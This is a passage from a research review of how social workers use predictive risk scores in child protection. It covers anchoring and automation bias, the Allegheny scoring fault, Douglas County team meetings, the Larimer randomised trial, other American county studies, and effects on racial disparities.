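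Moon and colleagues tested whether case notes could replace the scores, using records from an agency in the American Midwest that works to reunite children with their parents. A model built from scores on a parenting questionnaire was right 86.4 per cent of the time but identified only 16.7 per cent of the families in which the child did not go home. A model built from topics in the case notes identified 35.7 per cent of them. These percentages are based on very few children, because the questionnaire dataset covered only 145 families and most of them were reunited. Neither source predicted the outcome well, and the researchers concluded that notes are more useful for understanding how decisions are made than for forecasting them.

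### From a prediction to a decision

Suppose that a model overcame all these difficulties and predicted harm itself. A worker would still need to know what to do about it. The useful quantity for choosing help is the difference that the help would make:

benefit = probability of harm without help − probability of harm with help

A predictive risk model estimates how often the outcome followed given the help the agency did or didn't provide in the past, not how likely the outcome is with or without support. A council might have one family support worker to spare and two families to choose from. In the first family, the chance of harm is 35 per cent without support and 33 per cent with it, because the danger comes from a father's violence and the support consists of parenting advice. In the second, it is 12 per cent without support and 4 per cent with it. The first family would get the higher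 score, but support would reduce the chance of harm four times as much in the second, by 8 percentage points rather than 2.

Better prediction leads to better decisions only when the decision depends mainly on how likely something is. Screening fits this condition fairly well, since the worker is deciding whom to investigate and can find out the rest during the investigation. Early help fits it much less well, because the decision is about which support to offer and whether the parents will accept it. English councils have mostly tried prediction in early help, where this part of the argument is weakest. Saxena et al. (2023) object more broadly that even a mathematically fair model keeps to the narrow idea of risk found in administrative records and draws attention away from how agencies make decisions.

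This evidence does not establish that the statistical rule should lead in child protection. It supports a more modest conclusion: workers forget history and cling to first impressions, so they need an external check. Munro reached roughly this position in 1999. She called risk assessment instruments "invaluable aids" but did not think they could replace judgment, and she wanted aids that would draw attention to the old, written and statistical information people overlook. A score can prompt a worker to look again, but it does not show her which old referral she has forgotten, and trials are needed to test whether it improves her decision.

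When the What Works results came out, Claudia Megele, who chaired a national network of principal social workers, suggested a simpler use of the same data. She told Community Care that councils should put their resources into software that gathers a family's history and builds the chronology automatically. Without requiring any prediction, that would address the failure to use past history that Munro found in 16 of her 45 reports.

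## Anchoring, automation bias and disregard of the score

A social worker may rely too heavily on a risk score, disregard it or give it about the right weight, and an observer can't always tell which. Suppose a duty worker closes a referral about an eight-year-old boy despite a high score of 19. She may be ignoring useful information, or the boy's headteacher may have just told her something that the software has no record of. To judge her decision, researchers would need to know what she would have thought without the score and how accurate the score is, but they seldom know both.

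### How much weight a score deserves

A simple model treats the worker's final estimate as a weighted average:

final estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × own estimate

The weight w runs from 0, where the worker ignores the score, to 1, where she adopts it outright. The calculation requires a probability, so she must first convert a rank such as 20 into a percentage. Suppose she thinks the boy has a 10 per cent chance of leaving home within two years, and the tool's estimate is 35 per cent, the figure attached to Douglas County's top score. If w is 0.5, her final estimate is 0.5 × 35 + 0.5 × 10, or 22.5 per cent.

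The right weight depends on how accurate the score is compared with the worker. If neither is systematically too high or too low, and their mistakes are unrelated, the weight with the smallest average squared error is

w* = V(worker) / (V(worker) + V(score))

where V is the average squared distance between an estimate and the true probability. A worker whose V is twice the score's should give the score a weight of two-thirds, which would raise her estimate for the boy to about 27 per cent. Nobody has measured V for a real duty team, and the mistakes are partly related because the worker and the software read many of the same records. The formula is still useful for fixing what the terms mean. Over-reliance is a w above w*, and algorithm aversion is a w below it. Reliance is justified when w is close to w*, even if the case later turns out badly. Closing the boy's referral against a score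 of 19 can therefore be a justified use of the score.

Automation bias, a narrower term than over-reliance, means following an automated output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide it into errors of commission, such as investigating a family because the tool wrongly flagged it, and errors of omission, such as closing a worrying referral because the tool did not flag it.

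Psychologists first used the term "algorithm aversion" to describe people abandoning an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, often one they would forgive in a person. Some loss of confidence after a mistake is reasonable, so the bias is losing too much. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that research on automation bias has mostly concerned diagnosis and monitoring, such as pilots reading instruments, where there is a correct answer that a person could in principle find. Studies of aversion have mostly used forecasts, where even the best method is often wrong. Screening a child protection report is closer to forecasting, which makes aversion the more likely problem, but both biases can occur in the same office. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, concludes that reducing one bias does not automatically reduce the other.

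Anchoring means staying too close to the first figure or impression when later evidence should move the estimate. If the worker sees the score first, it can alter what she takes to be her own opinion. Suppose seeing a score of 35 per cent pulls her private estimate for the boy from 10 to 20 per cent. She then gives the score half the weight and arrives at 27.5 per cent. She believes she used a w of 0.5, but the effective weight was 0.7, because the score counted twice.

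In extreme cases of anchoring, a human check can do harm. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) proves that if a person chooses from items an algorithm has ranked and takes that ranking as the truth, the two together are always less accurate than the algorithm alone. The person makes errors of her own and adds no new information to offset them.

Confirmation bias affects which evidence a worker looks for and believes. A worker who already thinks the boy is safe may accept a low score without question but look for flaws in a high one. The weight she gives the score, w, is then large when the score agrees with her and small when it doesn't, so her average w could look sensible even if the score never changed a decision.

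### First impressions and the order of information

The worker's own first impression can also be the anchor. The professionals in Munro's inquiry reports decided early that a child was safe and held to that view through later allegations, with no algorithm involved. A worker like that would give a late-arriving score a w close to zero, which a researcher might attribute to algorithm aversion. The researcher can tell the two apart by checking how the worker treats other late evidence. If she also discounts a neighbour's phone call, the cause is her first impression and not the software.

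Designers therefore have to choose whether to show workers the score before the case file, which may anchor them to the score, or afterwards, which may leave them anchored to their own first view. According to research summarised in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who see a recommendation first are faster and more confident, but asking them for a provisional decision first helps to reduce their reliance on wrong recommendations.

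In an experiment with product reviews reported in *First Impressions* (2026), AI-written summaries influenced people's ratings more when shown before customers' reviews than after them. The customers' reviews had the same influence in either position. Shoppers have much less at stake than social workers. *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinicians reading medical images, adds that experts may have settled ways of deciding and may use AI differently from the online workers in most experiments. It also cites earlier work that found no anchoring effect from the order.

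*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) examines an experiment in which some people predicted a risk before seeing the AI's recommendation and others saw the recommendation from the start. The results suggest that predicting first can improve people's overall reliance on the AI without helping them tell which cases it is likely to judge better than they would.

The order matters to researchers too. As *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) explains, a person's independent judgment is visible only if they record it before the advice appears. With that record, anyone can work out the weight:

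w = (final estimate − own estimate) / (score − own estimate)

For the worker in the example, this is (22.5 − 10) / (35 − 10), or 0.5. The two studies of working American hotlines described below lack such pairs of numbers, so the researchers had to infer reliance from decisions and conversations.

In England, whether workers see the data before forming their own impression of a family depends on their job. A Bristol adviser who opens the linked report on a family before ringing anyone sees the data first. A lead professional who receives an automatic email about a new police incident may have known the family for months, so her existing impression of them is more likely to be the anchor.

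### Miscalculated scores in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, a software fault accidentally showed false scores to staff handling real reports of child abuse, which no ethics committee would let researchers do. Some of the tool's queries to the county's databases wrongly returned zero, so a family with several earlier referrals could appear to have none. A smaller part of the mismatch between the displayed and correct scores arose later, when the recorded roles of the adults changed, for instance because the county identified a different person as the perpetrator.

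De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the score each family should have had and compared it with the score shown to the call worker. If workers blindly followed the displayed score, families with the same displayed score would be equally likely to be investigated, whatever their correct score. The researchers excluded calls the county must investigate by law and families already under investigation. This left 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, covering the 19 months before the tool was introduced and the 17 months after.

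The study first checked that workers were using the tool at all. The county investigated about 45 per cent of referrals both before and after the tool was introduced, probably because its staff could not handle more. But among referrals with a correct placement score of 18 or more, the level that triggers the county's "mandatory" flag, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

Workers caught many of the scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 per cent of the underestimated referrals for investigation, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. The investigations mostly supported these decisions. After visiting, social workers opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families in this band, and for only 15 per cent of the rest. Workers also investigated around 30 per cent of the referrals with the lowest displayed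 scores, so they did not close referrals simply because the score was low.

Workers were less successful at resisting mandatory flags that should not have appeared. They investigated 66 per cent of all referrals displayed with a mandatory flag and 57 per cent of those with a wrong flag. They resisted wrong flags somewhat more than correct ones but still followed most of them, though closing a flagged case needed a supervisor's approval.

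In a later version of the study, De-Arteaga and colleagues used regression to allow for the month, the type of allegation and differences between call workers. They also reported how widespread the fault was. Of 10,946 referrals after the launch, only 22 per cent displayed exactly the right score, while 53 per cent displayed a score that was too low and 24 per cent one that was too high. Most of the errors were small, but the flag was missing from 1,958 of the 2,849 referrals that should have carried it, or nearly 70 per cent.

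Workers investigated those 1,958 referrals at about the same rate as the ones with a correct flag, which is good evidence against errors of omission, at least blind ones. The evidence on errors of commission is much more limited, because the software wrongly displayed a flag on just 41 referrals. The odds of investigation for these 41 were about two and a half times those for similar referrals without a flag, and once investigated they seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance. The researchers describe a "slight tendency" towards automation bias, which seems a fair description given the small number of cases.

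The size of the error was also not random. De-Arteaga and colleagues could partly predict it from other facts about a family, so families whose scores were too low may have been in more danger than their correct scores implied. The researchers conclude that the design can show that workers did not follow scores blindly, but that it can't prove automation bias from the investigation rates alone. They therefore also looked at which families received services, though the same agency also makes that decision.

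A more important limit on the good news is that call workers could detect this kind of mistake from the records. The fault mostly removed family history from the calculation but left it in the database, which they could open, so they only had to notice that a family with a long record had an oddly low score. Staff in Bristol similarly noticed that children they expected to see were missing from the exploitation list. If the record itself is wrong, for example because someone has typed a conviction into the wrong person's file, the score will reflect the same error and the worker will have no reason to doubt it.

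It is also unclear whether the workers were responding to the score itself or to the mandatory flag. In the regression, the change after the launch depended mainly on whether a referral qualified for the flag. Among correctly scored referrals, the odds of investigation rose by about 70 per cent for referrals that qualified and fell by nearly half for the rest. Each extra point on the score made hardly any difference on average, although there were signs of an effect among the higher scores. Workers may have been obeying the rule attached to the flag more than weighing the score.

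The researchers can't say why workers did as well as they did, but they suggest some reasons. Staff had the caller's account and the raw records, and many had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. The tool displayed the score without an explanation. An explanation might have helped workers notice the fault, or it might have looked so convincing that they stopped opening the records.

### Team discussions in Douglas County

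The Allegheny data record workers' decisions but not their discussions. Eiermann and colleagues recorded such discussions in Douglas County, which let them video its screening meetings soon after it introduced the Decision Aide. The 41 recordings that were good enough to transcribe cover 207 referrals. The county randomly assigned teams to work with or without the score, so only some of the discussions involved one.

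Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each referral, going through the family's history, then the new report, then their own opinions. Teams with access to the score had received three hours of training and were told to open it only after reaching an initial view, then take it into account. Some members admitted that they hadn't read the materials or didn't know which records went into the score. The software ran once a day, so some reports that arrived after five o'clock had no score, and teams sometimes guessed what it would have been.

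When a score agreed with the team's view, someone would say it sounded about right and the team would move on. The researchers never saw a team question a score that supported its decision. Teams paid attention to very high and very low scores but found those in between of little use. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another thought middling scores were useless.

Teams were just as indifferent to a score of 8, although the chart on the screen showed that the chance of removal at that score was below 5 per cent. That was fairly reassuring information for a team unsure about a referral. The researchers heard teams discuss the scores but never the percentages.

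Disagreements led to the longest conversations, which were nearly always about what was wrong with the score. Caseworkers said that it gave too much weight to the past and to factors like alcohol, and didn't reflect the family's present circumstances. They closed one referral with a score of 19 because the county had already investigated the concerns. They closed another with the same score, about suspected neglect, after reasoning that the boy was not malnourished, had soap to wash with and had eventually got home from school.

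Some of these objections were correct. The Decision Aide doesn't use the new report, so its score could not reflect that a mother had just injured her child. This is the kind of exception Meehl allowed in his broken-leg example. In four cases, the team closed the referral because the family was already seeing a social worker or a parent had been referred to a substance abuse counsellor. This is a sound reason not to open another investigation even if the prediction is accurate. Other objections were mistaken. One caseworker explained a presumably low score by saying that the family's only record was a drink-driving charge, but the model does not use parents' criminal records.

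Teams looked for faults only in the scores they disliked, which fits confirmation bias better than a general distrust of algorithms. Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance to the tool, and one caseworker said, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think."

In the transcripts, the researchers found only two decisions that a high score changed. In the first, the team had decided to close a report alleging physical abuse for lack of information. After a score of 16 appeared, a caseworker returned to some cuts that nobody could explain for certain and argued that the doubt was a reason to investigate. In the second, the team had decided to close a new report alleging sexual abuse of a child who already had an open referral. When the team saw a score of 20, a caseworker said that she was uncomfortable and that somebody needed to talk to the family. The team messaged the colleagues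 handling the open referral and proposed combining it with the new report.

In both cases the score led the team to re-examine evidence it already had, as a good prompt should. Both times, the team also moved towards investigating. The researchers report no case where a low score led a team to close a referral it had meant to pursue.

Two changes out of 207 would be under 1 per cent, but the true rate is higher because many of the teams never saw a score. Eiermann and colleagues also found no association between a referral's score and its likelihood of being investigated. However, their margin of error was wide enough that the odds of an investigation at a score of 20 could be about three times those at a score of 1. The caseworkers knew that researchers were filming them, and the county has since changed both the model and its meetings.

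*A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies* (Farley, Loper and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar routine in two American counties, based on 26 interviews and seven observations. A supervisor opened the score in a team meeting, and the team compared it with what they had discussed. Their decision might or might not match the score. Supervisors in particular valued the extra information. Frontline staff complained that the score often had little to do with the referral they were handling, and that they didn't understand how the tool produced it.

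### What practitioners say they do

British evidence on the same question is slight. Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed 13 practitioners, nine in the UK and four who worked for an American county that used a risk score. Four of the British practitioners used a dashboard that flagged children who met set criteria, such as poor school attendance. The other five were meant to have a machine-learning tool that produced a two-page briefing, but two had chosen not to use it and three were still waiting for it to go live. So most of the British interviewees were describing what they would do with such a tool.

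Snow counted nine people who combined the tool with their own judgment, five who ignored it and one who deferred to it. These add up to more than the 13 people in the study because some acted differently in different cases. Those who combined the two tended to understand what data the tool used and to accept that people make mistakes too. An American interviewee said that a score of 20 on a case she had meant to close would make her go back through it, though she might not change her mind.

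Each interview included invented cases. In one, a practitioner uses the dashboard to review an eight-year-old boy who is flagged on all five of its indicators. The practitioner has met the family twice and found no cause for concern. The parents and children get on well, and the boy and his brother seem calm and happy. One of the practitioners interviewed had said earlier that even five flags would not guide her decision. When given this case, she said she would investigate at once: "With five flags, that's very significant."

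Snow classed this as the only example of deference, but suggested that caution might explain it better than automation bias. The deference may not have been a mistake. Two pleasant meetings are weak evidence that a child is safe, as Munro's inquiry reports show, and something may have happened since. The case gave the practitioner no proof that the flags were wrong. A worker who dismissed five flags because she had once liked the family would be closer to the pattern that the inquiries criticised. The answer does show that people can misjudge their own habits, which is a problem for any study that relies on interviews.

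The term "aversion" should be applied with the same care. One dashboard user had visited a school to discuss a child flagged as high risk and learned that the child had died. She had repeatedly complained about out-of-date data and no longer expected it to improve, so she ignored the flags. Given what she knew, a low w was reasonable. A colleague on the same dashboard worked around the old data by using the flags to choose children, then asking partner agencies for current information two weeks before they met.

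Other interviewees had weaker grounds for disregarding the score. Some rejected the machine-learning tools because they thought software could not take account of what a worker notices on a home visit, unaware that both tools drew on case notes. An American practitioner said that a low score would never make her reverse a decision to investigate. One of her colleagues did not want to base decisions on purely historical data, although the tool's data was regularly updated.

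In another invented case, the tool rated a boy as low risk apart from some missed school. Practitioners were told that they had closed an almost identical case the week before, and that the child had turned out to be suffering abuse. Several said that they would now be more careful. Snow interprets this as a vivid memory distorting their judgment, but concedes that it might partly be sensible learning from new evidence. Seven of the nine people who combined the tool with their own judgment showed some bias of this kind, so adding the tool had not removed ordinary errors from their own part of the combined judgment.

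### An experiment with lawyers and judges

*Child welfare predictive risk models and legal decision making* (Trail, 2024) tested the effect of a risk score by assigning it at random. About 250 American lawyers, judges and law students with experience of child welfare or juvenile law read two cases adapted from real disputes in Texas. One involved possible medical neglect of Jonas, aged ten, and the other possible neglect of Carlos, aged five. Answering as if they were the judge, participants rated on six-point scales how likely they were to take the child into state custody, place him in a foster home or leave him with his mother. They then saw a low, medium or high risk score and answered the same questions again.

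Participants who saw a high score moved about 0.6 of a point further towards custody for Jonas, and 0.8 for Carlos, than those who saw a low score, after allowing for their first answers. They also became less willing to leave either boy at home. A medium score had a smaller effect, of about 0.3 to 0.4 of a point on the custody question.

Trail takes this as a sign that even a medium score makes people more cautious. The comparison can't establish that, because there was no group without a score. The medium score may have raised concern, or it may have had no effect while the low score reassured people.

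The first answer was always the best predictor of the second. Each extra point on the first answer was associated with an extra 0.76 to 0.90 points on the second. In the weighted-average model, that number corresponds to 1 − w, which would put w at about 0.1 to 0.24. This estimate is rough at best, because people's answers vary slightly at random when they answer the same question twice, and that alone would lower the number. People's confidence in their answers barely changed.

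These weights are small given that the survey described the algorithm to participants as 90 per cent accurate, to increase their confidence in it. Someone who believed that should have changed their judgement a lot, so the shift is not evidence of over-reliance. Trail notes that no real model discussed in the article is that accurate, and that Allegheny's has an AUC of between 0.7 and 0.8. A real judge who changed their judgement as much in response to a real score might be giving it too much weight.

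Participants had just given an answer, which probably made them reluctant to change it, but each repeated question began by reminding them of the new score, which invited a change. Only ten participants were judges, and the results have little direct bearing on English courts, where none of the tools described so far are in use. But the results do show that seeing a score can lead trained professionals to change a view they have already stated.

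### Why the studies differ

Allegheny's workers changed many decisions after their tool was introduced, Douglas County's teams changed almost none because of a score, and Trail's participants shifted a little. The studies differ in several ways that could explain these different results.

| Study | Cases | Who decided | When the score appeared | Time with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Real | One call worker, plus a supervisor for flagged cases | After an initial decision, according to Trail | First 17 months |
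| Eiermann and colleagues | Real | A team | After the team's discussion | Soon after launch |
| Snow | Invented cases and recollections | Individuals and teams | Varied by tool | Up to a year, or not yet in use |
| Trail | Invented, based on real disputes | One person | After a first answer | None |

Part of the contrast comes from what the researchers measured. A score changes a yes-or-no decision only if it moves the worker's estimate across a threshold. Suppose a worker investigates whenever she thinks the risk is above 30 per cent. If her own estimate is 10 per cent and the score is 35, she would have to give the score a weight (w) above 0.8 to change her decision. At a weight of 0.5, her estimate would rise to 22.5 per cent and she would still close the case. A researcher counting changed decisions, as in Douglas County, would record no effect even though the score had more than doubled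 her estimate, whereas Trail's scales could detect the shift. The two changed decisions are therefore a minimum estimate of the score's influence, though the speed with which teams explained away awkward scores suggests that they usually gave the score little weight.

Invented cases probably exaggerate the score's influence, because the score is one of the few facts in a one-page story. A Douglas County team had a family's whole record, the new report and what its members knew of local services. But mistakes in real cases have consequences, which can make the score more influential. In Snow's interviews, fear of missing something made five flags hard to dismiss. De-Arteaga and colleagues note more generally that staff may treat a hypothetical call differently from a real allegation of abuse.

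Deciding in a group has mixed effects. Douglas County teams opened the score after agreeing on a view aloud, so changing that view meant reopening the matter in front of colleagues. The case conferences that Munro describes also produced little open disagreement. Yet both reversals in Douglas County began with one person voicing a doubt, and a worker deciding alone has no colleague to do that. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people were less prone to automation bias when they had to answer to others for their decisions.

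The rule attached to the score may matter more than any of this. In Allegheny, the highest scores came with a flag, and anyone who wanted to close the case had to take an extra step. Douglas County told its teams that no score required any particular action. If, as the Allegheny regression suggests, the change depended more on the flag than on the score, workers in the two counties may have given the number itself fairly similar weight.

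All of the tools were new, and staff in both counties could fall back on their experience of screening reports without a score. Several of Snow's interviewees expected deference to grow as the tools became routine, but none of these studies followed workers long enough to find out whether it did.

In England, the Allegheny and Douglas County findings apply best to the front door. For early help, the most direct evidence comes from Snow's interviews with four users of one dashboard. A council with a predictive tool could learn more with little effort by asking staff to record their own estimate of the risk before and after seeing the score. With a few hundred pairs of estimates, it could calculate w for its own workers and, in time, compare it with how often the workers and the score were right.

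## Whether workers decide better when they see a score

A council could measure how much a score changes staff's estimates by asking for them before and after staff see it, but this would not show whether their decisions improve. To find that out, researchers have to compare children whose workers could see a score with similar children whose workers could not. The studies that have done this with real cases come from the United States. Three randomly varied who could see a score, and the others used a software limitation or the date a tool came into use.

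### What complementarity requires

A worker and a score are complementary if together they make better decisions than either would alone. If L is the average cost of the mistakes made, complementarity means that

L(worker with score) < the smaller of L(worker alone) and L(score alone)

Suppose a duty worker would decide 70 of 100 referrals correctly, and a rule based on the score would decide 75 correctly. Both are right on 55 referrals, only the worker is right on 15, only the rule is right on 20, and both are wrong on 10. If she always knew which of the two was right when they disagreed, she would get 90 right. If she tossed a coin each time they disagreed, she would average 72.5, better than she would do alone but worse than the rule. To beat the rule, she has to choose correctly in at least 21 of the 35 disagreements.

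The example shows that complementarity requires that the worker and the score each have information the other lacks. Otherwise they will be wrong about the same families. The worker must also be able to tell when to defer to the score, which is easier if she knows what it leaves out. If she knows that it doesn't include today's phone call, for instance, she can give the call its full weight without worrying about counting it twice.

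A trial that compares workers with and without a score can show that the score helps them, but this tests only half of the definition because the trial can't show that workers improve on the score.

### Hospital visits in a Colorado trial

The most detailed evidence comes from *Better Together?*, a paper by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills on a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. They do not name the county, but the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) places the trial in Larimer County in a summary of research on these tools. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate, and chose about 30 per cent.

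From November 2020 to March 2022, the county's software randomly assigned each reported household to one of two groups. In one group, the team could open a score for each child that, like Douglas County's, predicted removal from home within two years. In the other, the team had no score. Households stayed in the same group if someone reported them again. The trial covered 4,681 children, and teams recorded the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available. Grimon and Mills compared the whole groups, whether or not the team had looked at the score, so their results measure the effect of offering one.

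The researchers then used statewide records to count six kinds of hospital visit that earlier research had linked to maltreatment. They started counting 30 days after the referral to exclude most medical checks prompted by social workers.

| Type of visit | Visits per 100 children without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admission | 54.3 | −13% | 0.112 |
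| Injury | 16.6 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance use or exposure | 7.9 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 1.2 | −16% | 0.585 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and none of the six results is that low. For injuries, the published standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 43 per cent to a rise of about 2 per cent.

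All six numbers fell. Together they are stronger evidence than any one of them, but weaker than six independent results, because a single visit can count in several rows. Grimon and Mills combined the six into an equally weighted harm index, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Children whom the county removed during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on this index than the others, so access to the risk score lowered the index by about a ninth of that gap.

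The researchers registered the six outcomes in advance, but not the index that combines them. A simpler count of separate visits fell by 13 per cent (p = 0.10). Their most striking result, a 60 per cent fall in the share of children in the worst 1 per cent of the index (p = 0.004), was not in the registered plan either, yet their estimate of the tool's value for money depends on it. They multiply the roughly 20 extreme cases avoided by a public cost of $62,500 each and compare the total with the cost of building the tool and running it for two years, about $280,000. The trial is fairly good evidence that the score reduced harm, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

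The teams did not investigate more families when they could see scores, so any benefit probably came from choosing different ones. Among children whose referrals the teams closed, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score was available, though this difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The county did not investigate those children, so the most likely explanation is that the teams had become better at recognising who could safely be left alone. Investigators found an injury on about 11 per cent of the children they were sent to see when the score was available, compared with 6 per cent when it was not. This result is useful because it comes from social workers' records and not from hospitals.

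### How the score might have done alone

The county could not decide which reports to investigate by score alone. State law requires an investigation of some reports, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse, and prohibits investigating reports that do not describe abuse or neglect, whatever the family's history.

Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. They used children from the group without scores. Where the team had made the same decision as this rule, they kept the child's actual outcome. Where the team had investigated and the rule would not have, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation, which favours the rule. Where the team had closed the referral and the rule would have investigated, they calculated

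harm under the rule = the larger of (y − R) and H

where y is the child's actual harm, R is the assumed benefit of an investigation and H is the lowest possible value of the index.

Teams with the score did better than the rule for values of R below 1 standard deviation, which the researchers consider realistic, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract says teams with the score would outperform automation, which is a stronger claim than this result supports. Since the assumptions favour the rule, the teams' real advantage could be larger than the estimate.

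A less drastic alternative would be to make investigation compulsory only for the highest scores. When teams couldn't see the scores, children who would have scored 20 but whose referrals the teams closed went on to suffer harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average. When teams could see the scores, the figure was about 0.1 (p = 0.07 for the difference). A compulsory rule might have helped teams that couldn't see the scores, but it would have helped much less once they could.

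### Effects in other counties

Douglas County, Colorado, began a year-long randomised trial of a risk-scoring tool in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. The centre had developed the tool, and Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman evaluated it. They estimated that access to the score cut the time spent on each referral by about 5 per cent, as the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports. They also found some change in investigation rates, but did not detect an effect on what later happened to children.

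Eiermann and colleagues, who include all three evaluators, call the impact "unexpectedly modest". They suggest that it could not have been large because teams discounted scores that disagreed with them. The trial's design is another possible explanation. Douglas County randomised teams each day rather than families, so a family first discussed by a team without scores might next be discussed by a team with them. If half the teams had access, a family in the comparison group that was reported twice more would have a 75 per cent chance of at least one discussion with a score. The two groups would become more alike with every report, which would hide part of any benefit. The pandemic also disrupted the trial. Its results are compatible both with a useless tool and with one that helped about as much as Larimer's.

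In Northampton County, Pennsylvania, the score went to supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors with access saw the score alongside the usual case records. Children with the highest predicted risk became more likely to enter foster care and receive services, while little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

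A fourth county, in the western United States, supplied a natural experiment. Its case management system could display scores in morning screening sessions but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this limitation to study about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each linking one person to one referral. They used a difference-in-differences design, which in its simplest form is

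effect = change in morning sessions − change in afternoon sessions

Each change is the difference between before and after the tool was introduced. Subtracting one session's change from the other's removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally, such as a county-wide policy. The result would be wrong if something else had changed only in the mornings, for example if supervisors had started sending simpler reports to the morning sessions.

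Morning teams became less likely to investigate low-risk referrals, and they sent more of the families they did accept to a less intrusive assessment. They handled higher-risk referrals as before. The effects were modest, appeared mainly in the first months and then faded. The outcomes measured were the teams' own decisions, so we can't tell from them whether the families left alone were safe.

Allegheny County's experience also suggests that early results may not last. An independent evaluation published by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) counted an investigation as accurate if it led to further action or someone reported the child again within 60 days. The proportion of accurate investigations rose after the tool's launch, then fell part of the way back. Accuracy may have fallen slightly for children whose referrals the county closed.

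The Larimer results are less clear about whether the effect fades over time. The reduction in harm was similar for children who entered the trial in each of its first three quarters and absent for those who entered in the last. This may not be a sign of fading, because the last group had little time to go to hospital before the records ended.

### Racial disparities

Many critics expected risk scores to increase the number of Black families under investigation, because the models learn from past decisions that may have been biased. Oregon stopped using one tool after people raised this concern. The largest study of the question, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), compared nearly 80,000 referrals to Allegheny County from before and after it introduced its tool. Most of the referrals alleged neglect,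 and staff could choose whether to investigate each one.

Before it adopted the tool, the county investigated referrals involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than those involving white children. Afterwards, the gap narrowed by 3.3 points, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. Among referrals with similar allegations, family characteristics and scores, the gap narrowed by 3.1 points from 6.4, or almost half.

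Most of the change came from scores of 18 to 20, the range in which the county makes investigation the default. The gap in this range narrowed by 6 points, about 65 per cent. The gap across all scores narrowed sharply in the year of the launch and later widened again, but the reduction lasted among the highest scores. This suggests that the default narrowed the gap more than the score did.

The difference in how often children entered foster care within three months also fell by about half. Rittenhouse and colleagues checked this by using abuse allegations, which Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate with or without a tool, as a comparison group. They estimated a reduction of 1.7 percentage points, which was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Investigators did not see the score, so it could affect removals only by changing which families they visited. The county's 2024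 summary gives a larger reduction of 73 per cent, but that figure comes from an earlier draft of the study.

To check whether the county had narrowed the gap by missing more children in danger, the researchers counted closed referrals in which a child entered foster care within six months. These fell from 1.50 to 1.17 per cent of referrals involving white children, and from 3.02 to 2.70 per cent of those involving Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation also fell, from 21.7 to 17.8 per cent of referrals for white children and from 24.8 to 20.2 per cent for Black children.

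Missed cases fell proportionally more for white children. The researchers think this may be because the tool led to more high-risk white families being investigated. The narrower gap therefore does not mean that Black families had correspondingly fewer unwanted visits.

In before-and-after comparisons, changes that had other causes can also look like effects of the tool. The county's summary describes a 20 per cent fall in cases opened for services after discretionary referrals, but there was a similar fall after mandatory referrals, which the tool did not affect. Two of the three researchers in the racial disparities study disclose that they built the Allegheny tool. The study also reports that an unwarranted gap of 6 to 7 points remained between Black and white children with the same estimated potential for future maltreatment.

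The Colorado evidence on race is much thinner because the Larimer trial included only about 170 Black children. Among children with below-median scores, teams that did not see the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than other children in that range, while teams that saw it investigated both groups at similar rates. Some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so the direction of the change is more believable than its size.

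Grimon and Mills also estimate that access to the score cut differences in later harm by 50 to 80 per cent for several disadvantaged groups, but none of these reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of their paper reported a highly significant combined result, which they have since traced to a problem with a command in their statistical software.

One simulation suggests a reason to keep people involved. A rule that followed the score alone would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did, without reducing harm any further. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the Northampton score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes. Haim and Vaithianathan cite less reassuring research from elsewhere on tools used after screening. Investigations of low-income families rose in some counties, while disparities fell in others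 in the same state.

England can learn from the American results that a score trained on unequal decisions does not necessarily make new decisions more unequal. But the size of the American changes does not apply to England. About half of Allegheny's referrals involved a Black child, and the English systems described earlier have no equivalent of the county's default rule, which seems to have produced much of the improvement.

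### Attention or action

In Northampton, staff did more for the children with the highest scores. Larimer's teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often than before, but their choices seem to have improved. Grimon and Mills think the score redirected the teams' attention. Workers who had a summary of the family's past could spend less effort searching old records and more on what had changed.

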